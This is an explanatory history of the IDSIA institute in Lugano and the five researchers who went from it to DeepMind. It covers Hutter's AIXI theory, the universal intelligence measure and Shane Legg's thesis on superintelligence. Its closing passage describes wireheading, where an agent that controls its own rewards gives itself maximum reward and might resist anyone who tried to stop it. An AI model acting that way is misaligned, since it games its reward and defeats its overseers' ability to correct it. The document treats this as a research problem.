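# IDSIA in Lugano and the researchers who went from it to DeepMind

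## The institute in Lugano and who worked there

The Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence (IDSIA, from its Italian name) is a public research institute in Ticino, the Italian-speaking canton of southern Switzerland. In the 2000s its offices were in Manno, a small town outside Lugano. Five researchers who worked there between 2000 and 2011 later joined DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014: Marcus Hutter, Shane Legg, Alex Graves, Daan Wierstra and Tom Schaul. Legg was one of DeepMind's three founders.

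The dates and theses make it harder to see the five researchers as a single school of thought that moved from Lugano to London. They worked on different problems, the four doctoral students among them had two different supervisors, and the five were never all at the institute at the same time.

### From private foundation to public institute

Angelo Dalle Molle, an Italian businessman who had made his money with the artichoke aperitif Cynar, founded IDSIA in 1988. The Dalle Molle Foundation's *Angello Dalle Molle* gives the year as 1987. According to a short history of the institute by SUPSI, the University of Applied Sciences and Arts of Southern Switzerland, he hoped that computers would improve ordinary life and wanted researchers to work free of university bureaucracy. His foundation also started two sister institutes, now in Geneva and Martigny. All three have since become part of the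 academic system, though he had wanted to keep them separate from it.

IDSIA nearly closed before any of the five people in this report arrived. In its early years it relied on the foundation's money and substantial public funding. At the institute's 35th anniversary, the former cantonal official Mauro Martinoni recalled that IDSIA had a good reputation in the rest of Switzerland and a poor one in Ticino (USI, 2023). In 1993 Giuseppe Buffi put him in charge of the canton's university project and asked him to visit IDSIA. "The idea was to close it down," Martinoni said. A man in shorts and a T-shirt received him, but meeting Luca Maria Gambardella and Carlo Lepori, who both served as directors of the institute, gave him hope for it.

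The canton's decision to build its own university system saved IDSIA. Since 2000 the institute has belonged to both halves of that system: SUPSI, which does applied work, and the Università della Svizzera italiana (USI), which in those years was called the University of Lugano in English. By 2023 IDSIA had 130 staff.

It was much smaller in the period that matters here, though it already had a reputation. In 1997 the magazine *Business Week* put it fourth in the world for "biologically inspired" computer science and among the top ten for AI as a whole, as IDSIA still likes to recall. The biography in 

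 of Jürgen Schmidhuber, who became a director in 1995, adds that it was the smallest of those ten laboratories. A magazine survey is thin evidence of quality, but it does mean that people outside Ticino had heard of IDSIA before Hutter or any of the students arrived.

### Ants, neural networks and a theory of agents

In the 2000s, IDSIA consisted of a handful of small groups. The institute's description of itself in *IDSIA*, a partner page for the European research project MindRACES, lists neural networks, reinforcement learning, "optimal universal artificial intelligence", operations research, complexity theory and robotics.

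Gambardella, who led the institute for 25 years according to USI (2021), worked on ant colony optimisation. Real ants find short routes to food because they leave scent on the ground and tend to follow the strongest trail. The software version sends out many simulated ants that build routes partly at random. It then strengthens the trail along the shorter routes and sends out more ants, which favour those stretches. The method suits delivery rounds and similar planning problems. None of the five researchers who went to DeepMind made a career of it.

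Schmidhuber's group built artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. Training gradually changes the strength of the connections until the network gives useful outputs. Graves, Wierstra and Schaul were all doctoral students of Schmidhuber's.

Hutter worked on the theory of an ideal general agent, which he called AIXI. It is a mathematical definition of a machine that, given unlimited computing power, would do as well as possible in any environment a computer could simulate. In this literature, an agent is anything that receives observations from its surroundings and acts on them. A chess player is an agent because it sees the opponent's moves and makes its own. The agent also receives a reward, a number that indicates how well it is doing.

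Reinforcement learning was the main common ground between Hutter's theory and Schmidhuber's networks. Wierstra's *A Study in Direct Policy Search* (2010) describes an agent that learns by trial and error to maximise some long-term measure of its rewards, without being told the right move. Graves's *Supervised Sequence Labelling with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2008) instead uses supervised learning, in which the trainer supplies the correct answer with every example, to transcribe speech and handwriting. Wierstra trained neural networks with rewards while Graves, in the same group, mostly did not, so the division between the groups was not quite one between theory and reinforcement learning.

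Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do. Superintelligence is a machine far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Neither was a mainstream research topic at the time. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) still had to introduce AGI as the interest of a particular community looking for new approaches to general-purpose AI.

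### Five careers, with dates

| | At IDSIA | Doctoral supervisor | Doctorate | Entry to DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus Hutter | 2000–2006 | (arrived with a doctorate) | LMU Munich, in physics | 2019 |
| Shane Legg | 2003 or 2004 to 2008 | Hutter | University of Lugano, June 2008 | 2010, as co-founder |
| Alex Graves | by 2006, to about 2008 | Schmidhuber | TU Munich, June 2008 | by January 2014 |
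| Daan Wierstra | probably by 2006, to about 2010 | Schmidhuber | TU Munich, March 2010 | early, as "fourth member" |
| Tom Schaul | 2007–2011 | Schmidhuber | TU Munich, June 2011 | 2013 |

Hutter came first, with a doctorate in particle physics and experience of applied research at a medical software company. He writes in *Marcus' Artificial Intelligence Page* that he hired Legg as a doctoral student and Jan Poland as a postdoctoral researcher in 2003, both to investigate AIXI, and added Daniil Ryabko as another postdoc in 2005. The small team did not stay together for long, because Hutter left in 2006 for the Australian National University in Canberra, according to the Lifeboat Foundation. He writes in *HomePage of Marcus Hutter* that he "moved to DeepMind in London" thirteen years later.

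Legg, a New Zealander trained in mathematics, worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies, before returning to academia in 2003. That date comes from the Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010), which announced a talk he gave in Oxford. In his thesis, dated June 2008, Legg writes of the last four years at IDSIA, which suggests he started in 2004. Perhaps Hutter hired him in 2003 and he started some months later, or perhaps he was rounding. Hutter, his supervisor, was in Australia for roughly the second half of the doctorate. USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), the notice of Legg's defence, lists Hutter as research advisor, with a Canberra affiliation, and Schmidhuber as co-advisor.

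Legg, the only one of the five with a Lugano doctorate, defended his thesis on 17 June 2008. Two days later the Technical University of Munich accepted Graves's thesis. Both men had worked at IDSIA, but their degrees come from universities in different countries, which regularly causes confusion. DeepAI's *Alex Graves*, for example, credits him with "an AI PhD from IDSIA". The title pages of Graves's, Wierstra's and Schaul's theses all give Munich. The likely reason is that Schmidhuber also held a professorship in Munich from 2004 to 2009 and became a professor at the University of Lugano only in 2009. In his CV, Schaul (2014) describes his doctorate as "TU Munich, jointly with IDSIA", which is probably the fairest description for all three.

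The arrival dates of Graves and Wierstra are less certain. Graves was at IDSIA by 2006, when he, Fernández and colleagues gave the institute's Manno address in *Connectionist Temporal Classification*. *Offline Handwriting Recognition with Multidimensional Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves and Schmidhuber, 2008) lists his affiliation as Munich. The best evidence for Wierstra is the MindRACES page, which lists both him and Hutter as IDSIA members and so probably dates from before Hutter left. Schaul's dates are firm because he gives them himself. He arrived in 2007, the year after Hutter left.

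Not everyone went straight from Lugano to DeepMind. Graves held postdoctoral posts in Munich and then in Toronto, under the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Schaul spent 2011 to 2013 at New York University with Yann LeCun, another leading figure in the field. Both had learned some of what they brought to DeepMind outside Lugano, and the same must be true of Hutter after his years in Australia.

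### Who knew whom

The acknowledgements in Legg's thesis on superintelligence are the best single piece of evidence that the theorists and the neural network people had much to do with each other. Legg first thanks Hutter for going through his work carefully and in detail. He then gives "a special thanks" to his reading group, six people who checked most of the thesis for typos and poorly explained passages. Two of the six were Schaul and Wierstra, who years later worked at DeepMind, which Legg co-founded.

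Legg then gives a longer list of colleagues "both at IDSIA and other research centres" whose conversation had benefited his research. It includes Graves, Schmidhuber, Poland, Ryabko, the neural network researcher Faustino Gomez and the French computer scientist Laurent Orseau. This list is weaker evidence, because people put names on such lists out of politeness as well as gratitude, and Legg does not say what any of them contributed. He is more specific about Alexey Chernov, who encouraged him to turn a few short proofs into a full paper, which Legg calls a turning point.

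The other theses mostly support this. Graves thanks Schaul for proofreading and Hutter for "mathematical assistance" with the chapter on connectionist temporal classification, his method for training a network on unsegmented speech or handwriting. Hutter's help is surprising because his theoretical work seems far removed from Graves's practical method. In *Studies in Continuous Black-box Optimization* (2011), Schaul counts Wierstra and Gomez among the colleagues who became friends, and includes a "Shane" and an "Alex", surely Legg and Graves, in a long list of first names. Schaul also helped to organise the 2010 Conference on Artificial General Intelligence in Lugano, so his interest in the subject went beyond proofreading. The exception is Wierstra, whose short acknowledgements name Schmidhuber, Schaul and a few other co-authors but neither Legg nor Hutter.

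The acknowledgements in the four theses also show that all four students had money from the Swiss National Science Foundation, the country's main public funder of basic research. Legg had two of its grants and Graves three. Wierstra's single grant was one of Graves's three, and Schaul had a different one, making six grants in all. Neither of Legg's grants appears in the other three theses, which is consistent with two research programmes that shared a corridor and a funder but had separate budgets. Legg knew he had been lucky. He thanked the foundation for its backing and wrote that "many funding agencies are not willing to support such blue-sky research." The foundation later gave him a postdoctoral grant, and by March 2010 he was at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit of University College London.

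### The sale to Google, seen from Lugano

Google bought DeepMind on 26 January 2014. About two weeks later, USI published *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014), which gave the price as around 500 million dollars. The statement presented Legg as one of the university's own doctoral graduates and named Graves, Wierstra and Schaul as other DeepMind employees who had belonged to Schmidhuber's research group. A shorter notice on IDSIA's website described Legg as a former doctoral student in the group and Wierstra as "the fourth member of DeepMind", and added that other DeepMind staff had come from it too.

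Both institutions had an obvious interest in a share of the credit, and their statements mislead by leaving out Hutter, who hired Legg and supervised his thesis. They place Legg in Schmidhuber's group, which is defensible, since Schmidhuber was his co-advisor and the institute's scientific director. In a comment for the university, Schmidhuber said he was impressed by how Legg had combined "entrepreneurial flair with his knowledge of the Deep Learning sector". Legg had written his thesis on Hutter's field, however, and not on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, which was Schmidhuber's field.

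The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, a speaker biography, restates the phrase about the fourth member as the claim that DeepMind's first four members included two former doctoral students from Schmidhuber's laboratory. With the same caveat about Legg, that is accurate, but it is easy to misremember as two of the founders. Of DeepMind's three co-founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, only Legg came from IDSIA. Wierstra was an early recruit.

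## Marcus Hutter and the theory of an ideal general agent

Marcus Hutter had the idea for AIXI before he worked in Lugano. The first paper on it, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, is dated 3 April 2000, when he worked in medical software, and gives a Munich street address. According to his own page on the paper, he presented it at IDSIA two days later. A further report that December gave the institute's address. Much of the work that turned AIXI into a theory happened in Lugano, including the optimality proofs of 2002 and the 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

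Hutter began by imagining unlimited computing power. A machine could then play perfect chess by searching every line of play, but driving a car would still be hard because nobody has defined the problem exactly. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), he proposed AIXI as the missing definition for AI as a whole.

### Complexity, prediction and planning

AIXI rests on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Write the object as a string x of zeros and ones and choose a general-purpose computer U, called the reference machine. Then

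K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A trillion coin flips almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the full record will reproduce them. Switching to another reference machine adds at most the length of a translator program, which is the same for every x, so for long strings the choice hardly matters.

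No program can compute K for every string. We can run more and more programs and record which ones print x, but some programs run forever, and no general method identifies them. The shortest program found so far may not be the shortest one that prints x, because a shorter program that is still running might print it later.

Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of the field, turned a closely related idea into a method of prediction in 1964. If U is given random coin flips as its program, any particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ). The probability that the output starts with x is therefore the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output starts with x. Solomonoff called this algorithmic probability. Hutter calls it the universal prior and writes it as ξ. The method predicts what comes next by discarding every program that contradicts the data so far and combining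 the predictions of the rest according to their weights. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Legg and Hutter, gives the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The next number could be 10, by the rule 2k, or 58, by the rule 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48. Both rules fit, but the first takes a much shorter program and so gets much more weight.

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the method works for data from any computable source μ. The expected squared errors in its predicted probabilities, summed over the infinite future, total at most ½ ln 2 · K(μ), up to an additive constant. For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, that is about 35. Because the total is finite, the expected squared errors must approach zero.

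A predictor only watches, whereas an agent affects what happens next. Hutter therefore let the programs take the agent's actions as input and print what it would observe and how much reward it would get. The agent looks ahead as a chess program does, through its own possible moves and the possible replies, except that it averages over the replies where a chess program assumes the worst one. In one line:

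aₖ := argmax(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here k is the present step and m is the last step of the agent's life. Each a is an action, and each e is a percept, made up of an observation and a reward r. The brackets directly after argmax, max and Σ show what each ranges over. The final sum is over every program q that prints the percepts e₁…eₘ when U runs it with the actions a₁…aₘ as input, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits.

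The formula is easiest to read from the right. It weighs each possible future by the programs that would produce it, multiplies by the rewards in that future, and works back step by step to the best action now. For example, two programs might still fit the past, one 5 bits long and the other 8, with one step remaining. The short program gives a reward of 1 for pressing the left button and 0 for the right. The long program gives 5 for the right button and 0 for the left. After weighting, the left button is worth 1/32 and the right 5/256, so AIXI presses left. If the long program gave 10 for the right button, AIXI would press right. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that the name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi).

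### What Hutter could prove

In the 2003 overview, Hutter expected AIXI to be universally optimal, meaning that no other program could learn to solve problems significantly faster. This was the overview's strongest claim, but he had no proof of it. "We cannot have a proof if we don't know what to prove," he wrote, and he gave examples of the difficulty.

In one example, there are two possible worlds, and the agent's first action permanently determines its reward. In one world, action 1 leads to "heaven", with full reward, and action 0 leads to "hell", with no reward. In the other world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that does not know which world it is in will get no reward in one of them, whichever action it takes first, so no agent can approach the best possible result in every environment.

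Another example shows that an agent cannot learn quickly in every environment. Only one of N possible actions ever earns a reward, and the agent has no clue which, so it can only try them in turn. N grows like 2^K, where K is the complexity of the environment. If K is 20 bits, that is about a million attempts. Solomonoff's bound for pure prediction grows only in proportion to K, and Hutter showed that no comparable bound holds in general for agents that act.

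He proved two weaker results. The first is that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in some. The second is that if a single agent can approach the best possible average reward in every environment of a class, an agent built like AIXI for that class will too. Such classes include repeated games and bandit problems, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines. The second result does not cover AIXI itself, because AIXI is built for the class of all computable environments, which includes the heaven and hell worlds.

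*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that does nothing, so the property is worth very little. For any policy and any rival that acts differently, there is a computable environment that gives the policy high reward and gives the rival none once their actions first differ. No rival can therefore do at least as well as the policy in every environment.

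Their paper also seriously undermined the idea that the choice of reference machine hardly matters. Hutter had written in 2003 that AIXI depends on it "(slightly)". Leike and Hutter built a machine that gives a large weight to one particular world, in which any departure from a chosen policy leads to hell. As long as the agent follows that policy, this world looks exactly like the ordinary ones, so the agent never gets evidence against it. AIXI then sticks to the policy for as long as it expects more than a tiny reward, ε, from doing so. If the policy is to predict every third bit of a sequence correctly and get the rest wrong, AIXI scores one third, which is worse than random guessing. The machine does not look absurd by the usual standard, the length of the translator, because with ε at one thousandth it needs at most ten extra bits to imitate a normal machine.

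A pure predictor recovers from a bad start because it keeps receiving new data whatever it does, but AIXI may never take the action that would correct its early errors. Laurent Orseau, one of the colleagues Legg thanked in his thesis, had already proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) that AIXI can be suboptimal in a certain sense.

One reply is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent does this, and its average performance converges to the optimum whatever the reference machine. But it has to take actions that it rates as very likely to be harmful or dangerous, and it may enter a trap it cannot leave. Another reply is to look for "natural" reference machines. Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily machines simulate each other, and found that the calculation has no solution. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026)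 offers a partial answer, a condition that any class of well-behaved machines would have to meet. Leike and Hutter themselves concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which seems right but is a substantial retreat from the "parameter-free" theory of 2000 to 2005.

### AIXItl and the Gödel machine

AIXI needs the combined weight of all programs that fit the past, which no computer can compute, for the same reason that none can compute K. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) determined how uncomputable the various forms of Solomonoff's prior are. Hutter knew of the basic problem from the start, and his first paper included AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle.

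The t and l in AIXItl are limits on time and length. AIXItl runs every program of up to l bits for up to t steps per decision. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward to come, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. To keep inflated estimates from winning, it only admits programs for which it has found a formal proof that their estimates are never too high.

There are about 2^l programs to run for t steps each, so a decision takes on the order of t·2^l steps. At l = 100 bits, roughly a dozen letters of text, 2^l is about 10^30. AIXItl also requires a search for proofs, which happens only once, but Hutter expected it to take far more computation than all the decisions an agent would make in any reasonable lifetime. AIXItl also misses any good program whose merits have no short proof. It is a proof of principle that could run on toy problems at best.

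Hutter defended the theory by arguing that it is useful to separate how much data an agent needs from how much computing it needs. If AIXI is given a message encrypted with RSA, the widely used public-key method, together with the public key, it needs hardly any more data to read the message, because the public key determines the private one. Working out the private key takes an enormous amount of computing time, which the theory leaves out. Critics can fairly say that this omits the hard part of AI, and Hutter partly agreed: "We seem to have transferred the AI problem just to a different level." He still thought it was an achievement to have reduced AI to a question about computation.

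Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from 2003, was the other Lugano design for an optimal general machine, and it also relies on proofs. It starts with ordinary software for acting in the world, a program that searches for proofs, and axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and the goal. When the search finds a proof that a certain change to the code will achieve more than keeping the code and continuing to search, the machine makes the change. It can rewrite anything, including the proof search, whereas AIXItl's selection procedure never changes. The design's weakness is that a useful change may have no proof, or none short enough to find, in which case the machine keeps running its original software. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists the Gödel machine among the alternatives prompted by AIXI's limitations.

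### One score for every agent

AIXI has the highest possible average reward over all computable environments, provided that simpler environments count for more. Legg and Hutter used the same average to score every other agent:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π,μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over all computable environments μ. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, and V(π,μ) is the total reward that π can expect in it. *Universal Intelligence* includes only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. This keeps V between 0 and 1 and removes the need to choose how heavily to discount rewards in the distant future.

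In a toy version with two environments, a complexity of 3 bits gives one a weight of 1/8, and a complexity of 10 bits gives the other a weight of 1/1024.

| Agent | Reward in the 3-bit environment | Reward in the 10-bit environment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.8 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Specialist | 0.2 | 1 | 0.026 |

The specialist is perfect at the complex task but still scores about a quarter as much. A lead of 1/128 in the simple environment is enough to offset failing completely in the complex one, even against an agent that is perfect there. The real sum includes infinitely many complex environments, but the weights add up to at most 1, so environments beyond some level of complexity add almost nothing to the score. Legg and Hutter intended this. By their measure, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores lower than a crude program that keeps a table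 of which actions have worked, because Deep Blue can only play chess.

The case for the weights depends entirely on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests reward its use, as in the 2, 4, 6, 8 question. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. The argument from intelligence tests is weak, since it shows what people who set tests value but little about which environments matter.

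*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* makes the more practical objection that many agents would outperform AIXI on Earth because they start out knowing a lot about it, and that nobody should want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Genewein and colleagues have a good answer, which is that AIXI is a learning method, so the fair comparison is with an AIXI that has already seen the same training data as those agents.

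The choice of reference machine is a harder problem. Leike and Hutter showed that for any AIXI there is a machine under which it scores close to 0 while some other agent scores close to 1. There is also a machine under which doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy. An agent's score therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses a reference machine.

The score is also uncomputable because K is. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks. That makes the score practical, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights, which Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid. In their DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues use the score to make sense of the idea that intelligence lies on one continuous scale, not as a literal measure, and this is probably the most it can support.

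### An agent outside its own world

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is simulating him. AIXI is in a similar position because it considers only computable worlds and is not itself computable, so none of those worlds contains it. It assumes that nothing in its environment can overwrite the way it chooses actions, and it cannot properly represent a second AIXI.

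By 2003, Hutter had noticed a related practical problem. A robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly flat and then stop for good, with no chance to learn from the mistake. He concluded that a robot needs some built-in instincts, as animals do.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that works on AI risk, found one way to put the agent inside its world. They gave both the agent and the possible worlds access to a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that can answer questions about machines that consult it. This puts agent and world on the same level and lets the agent reason about others like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach but note that it still assumes unlimited computing power.

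They also tested the most obvious repair, letting the agent predict its own actions with the same universal prior it uses for everything else. This can fail in a very simple world that just repeats each action back as a reward. However, the failure requires a sequence of actions chosen to cause it, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever produce one itself. Rescaling the prior so that its probabilities add up to 1 removes the failure in all worlds without randomness.

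*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a Google project with Hutter among the authors, goes further by describing agents that also predict their own actions. This matters when two copies of one agent play the prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Standard game theory recommends defecting, but an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice will cooperate, and so will the copy.

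### Canberra, DeepMind and the theory since 2011

While in Australia, Hutter also worked at NICTA, a research centre for information technology. He is now a senior researcher at DeepMind and an honorary professor in Canberra. During his time in Australia, Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published the best-known practical version of AIXI, in 2011. It replaces the sum over all programs with a mixture of much simpler predictors, and it samples possible futures instead of examining them all. The program learned several small games from experience alone, including noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man. It could run on an ordinary computer because it lacked most of AIXI's generality.

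Hutter also runs a contest, with 500,000 euros in prize money, for compressing a large sample of human knowledge. The contest is directly linked to his theory because a good predictor makes a good compressor. In 2024 he published a new textbook, *Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, and gave a keynote called "ASI Safety via AIXI" at the Australian AI Safety Forum. On his homepage, he credits his books with "the first sound and complete theory of super-intelligent machines", though "complete" is an overstatement given the results of 2015.

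Research on the theory continues. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lets AIXI pursue goals other than maximizing a sum of rewards and works out when a best policy still exists. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) rebuilds the agent with quantum information.

The report by Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, Legg and Orseau, is the most telling document for DeepMind. They use "AGI" for a system that matches a median human on most cognitive tasks, and "superintelligence" for one that outdoes large organisations of experts. AIXI is at the top of this scale. They also connect the theory to today's language models, which learn by predicting text. Training a large enough predictor on varied enough data can count as a rough approximation to Solomonoff induction, and planning would then be added, as in AIXI. The authors acknowledge that this explanation came after the fact.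 They compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which does not tell anyone how to build an engine, and write that "arguably modern AI developments are not mainly driven by Universal AI theory".

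## Shane Legg: from a thesis on superintelligence to DeepMind

Most of Shane Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, is mathematics about AIXI and about what ordinary programs can achieve. Legg asks whether anyone could build a superintelligent machine, and whether they should, only in the fourteen-page last chapter. He called the thesis's title "deliberately provocative" and its subject "almost taboo" among researchers. Two years later he co-founded DeepMind, which set out to build general AI.

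### Why a very general predictor cannot be simple

By 2008 several people had tried to turn AIXI into something a computer could run, but every version had lost most of AIXI's generality. In chapter 5 of his thesis, Legg asks whether they had overlooked a better method or reached a real limit. He studies prediction because an agent has to predict rewards in order to pursue them, so a limit on predictors is also a limit on agents. A predictor here is a program that reads a sequence of zeros and ones and guesses the next bit. It has learned the sequence if it makes no mistakes after some point. Legg allows it unlimited time, memory and data.

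Even so, no predictor learns every computable sequence. For any predictor, a program can generate a sequence by working out the predictor's next guess, writing down the opposite bit, showing the predictor that bit, and repeating this forever. The sequence is computable because a program generates it, and the predictor gets every bit wrong. Guessing at random does not help much, because the program can estimate how likely the predictor is to guess 0 or 1 and write down the less likely bit. The predictor then does no better than a coin toss.

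The program that generates this sequence is barely longer than the predictor, since it only adds an instruction to flip each guess. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence, so a predictor that can learn all sequences of complexity up to n bits must have a complexity of roughly n bits or more.

Such predictors exist, and Legg describes one. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and copies the next bit from one that agrees with the data so far. To determine when to stop waiting for the others, it needs a built-in count of how many of these programs print forever. That count takes about n bits to write down and accounts for nearly all of the predictor's complexity.

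A complex sequence can still be easy to learn. A random string of a million bits, repeated forever, has high Kolmogorov complexity, but a tiny program that looks for repetition will learn to predict it. Legg therefore proposes a second measure, the length of the shortest program that can learn to predict the sequence. Sequences that score high on this measure take an enormous amount of computation to produce, because one small, fixed predictor can learn every sequence that some program can generate in fewer than 2ⁿ steps to the nth bit, for all large n.

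The last result in the chapter is a limit on proof. For any consistent set of axioms that can express the claim "this program learns every sequence of complexity up to n", there is a value of n above which the axioms cannot prove the claim about any program, even though it is true of infinitely many. If they could, a short program could search through all possible proofs, find one, and print the predictor it was about. The search program would only have to contain the axioms and n, and n takes about log n bits to write down. But the predictor has a complexity of at least about n bits, and for large n a program that short cannot print anything that complex. Legg puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text, for reasonable choices of axioms and reference machine.

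Legg concluded that work on very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour". This describes AI research since then well, though probably not because of his theorems. They concern predictors that succeed on every sequence up to some complexity, including sequences that no computer could produce in the lifetime of the universe. Transcribing speech or writing software doesn't require such a predictor. Legg recognised this difference and suggested limiting the computing time of both the sequences and the predictors, which he expected to be much harder to analyse. His results rule out a short program that can be proved to be enormously general, but they have little bearing on a system that is merely very good at the sequences people care about.

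### Three routes to a superintelligent machine

In the final chapter Legg first argues that the human brain is nowhere near the limit of what is possible. A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time used 10 megawatts, 400,000 times as much. An axon, the fibre that carries a nerve cell's signals, is about 20 times thicker than a wire on a 2008 microchip. Legg calculated that the wire carried signals 4 million times faster and could switch 20 million times as often. He assumed that signals in the wire travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, which is too fast, but his argument would hold with a much lower figure. Machines can also copy knowledge to one another, which would make education obsolete.

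None of this means that people can build such a machine, so Legg went through three ways of trying.

One was to scale down AIXI. Legg's own attempt, based on a set of Hutter's handwritten derivations, ended as an improvement to temporal difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning for estimating how much reward will follow from each situation. After every step, the program moves its estimate for the previous situation towards the reward it has just received plus its estimate for the new situation. Someone normally has to tune the size of that move by hand. Legg and Hutter found a formula that sets it automatically and makes bigger moves when the program has more experience of the new situation than of the old one. On a random walk through 21 states, the new method learned faster than the standard one and ended with more accurate estimates. Legg conceded, however, that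 the equations no longer looked much like AIXI.

Another route was to simulate a brain. Legg argued that this would not require understanding how thought works, only copying the basic parts accurately and connecting them correctly. He was encouraged by the uniformity of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles perception, language and planning. It has the same six layers nearly everywhere. When researchers rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the hearing area and signals from the ears went to the visual area, each area learned to handle its new input. A single learning method might therefore explain most of what the neocortex does.

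He also estimated the computing power required. The human cortex has about 10¹⁴ connections between nerve cells, and the cells can fire about 100 times a second, which gives 10¹⁶ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer in 2008 reached 10¹⁵. Legg called the estimate crude and added that if it was a hundred times too low, the world would have to wait ten years for a big enough machine. Supercomputers passed 10¹⁶ in 2011 and 10¹⁸ in 2022, so his hardware forecast was roughly right, but the big advances in AI over those years did not come from simulated brains.

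The third route was artificial evolution. Natural evolution took billions of years, but most of that time went into reaching multicellular life, and it never selected for intelligence as such. A programmer could skip that stage and select for intelligence directly. Legg suggested using the universal intelligence measure, testing candidates on trivial problems first and then adding harder ones. He expected two main difficulties. If selection is too strict, the whole population soon consists of close relatives of the current best candidate, and progress stops. The method might also need more computing power than anyone has. In that case, he suggested asking volunteers to donate computer time, as they already did for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

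The passage that has held up best is a short one in his discussion of theory, where Legg wrote that perhaps a breakthrough was more likely to come from someone discovering an elegant and powerful algorithm that could efficiently predict many kinds of sequences. He listed neural networks among about a dozen techniques that might suddenly advance. The transformer, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, comes fairly close to this description. It learns to predict the next item in a sequence, and much the same design works for text, images, sound and computer code. The word "elegant" only partly fits, because the training goal can be stated in a sentence but nobody derived the design from a theory of prediction. Legg deserves credit for describing the possibility of such a breakthrough, but he didn't forecast it, and said he had no way of estimating how likely it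 was.

### Two pages on whether to build it

The section on whether intelligent machines are a good idea takes up about two pages. Legg begins with the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Each machine could then design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Legg himself argues that people should start thinking about the ethics of such machines now. Humans dominate the Earth because of their intelligence, so a machine with far more of it would have enormous power, for good or ill. None of the routes to such a machine is certain to fail, and even a small probability of success is a good reason to start. Ethical thinking tends to lag behind technology, and people argued for centuries over principles as basic as racial equality, so waiting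 until the machines are nearly here would leave too little time.

Critics could object that anyone can make a small probability sound urgent by attaching a huge consequence to it. Legg partly answers this in the previous ten pages, where he argues that the probability is not negligible. More seriously, he never explains why a superintelligent machine would do harm. He mentions "some kind of a nightmare scenario" and observes that power amplifies intention, but does not say where a bad intention would come from.

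An answer was available in chapter 4 of the thesis, where Legg replies to critics of the universal intelligence measure. He notes that an agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum forever, and he compares this to a person taking the perfect drug. Researchers now call this wireheading and treat it as a serious safety problem, because an agent might resist anyone who tried to stop it. Legg treated it as a problem with his definition, solved it by placing the rewards outside the agent, and did not return to it in the chapter on danger.

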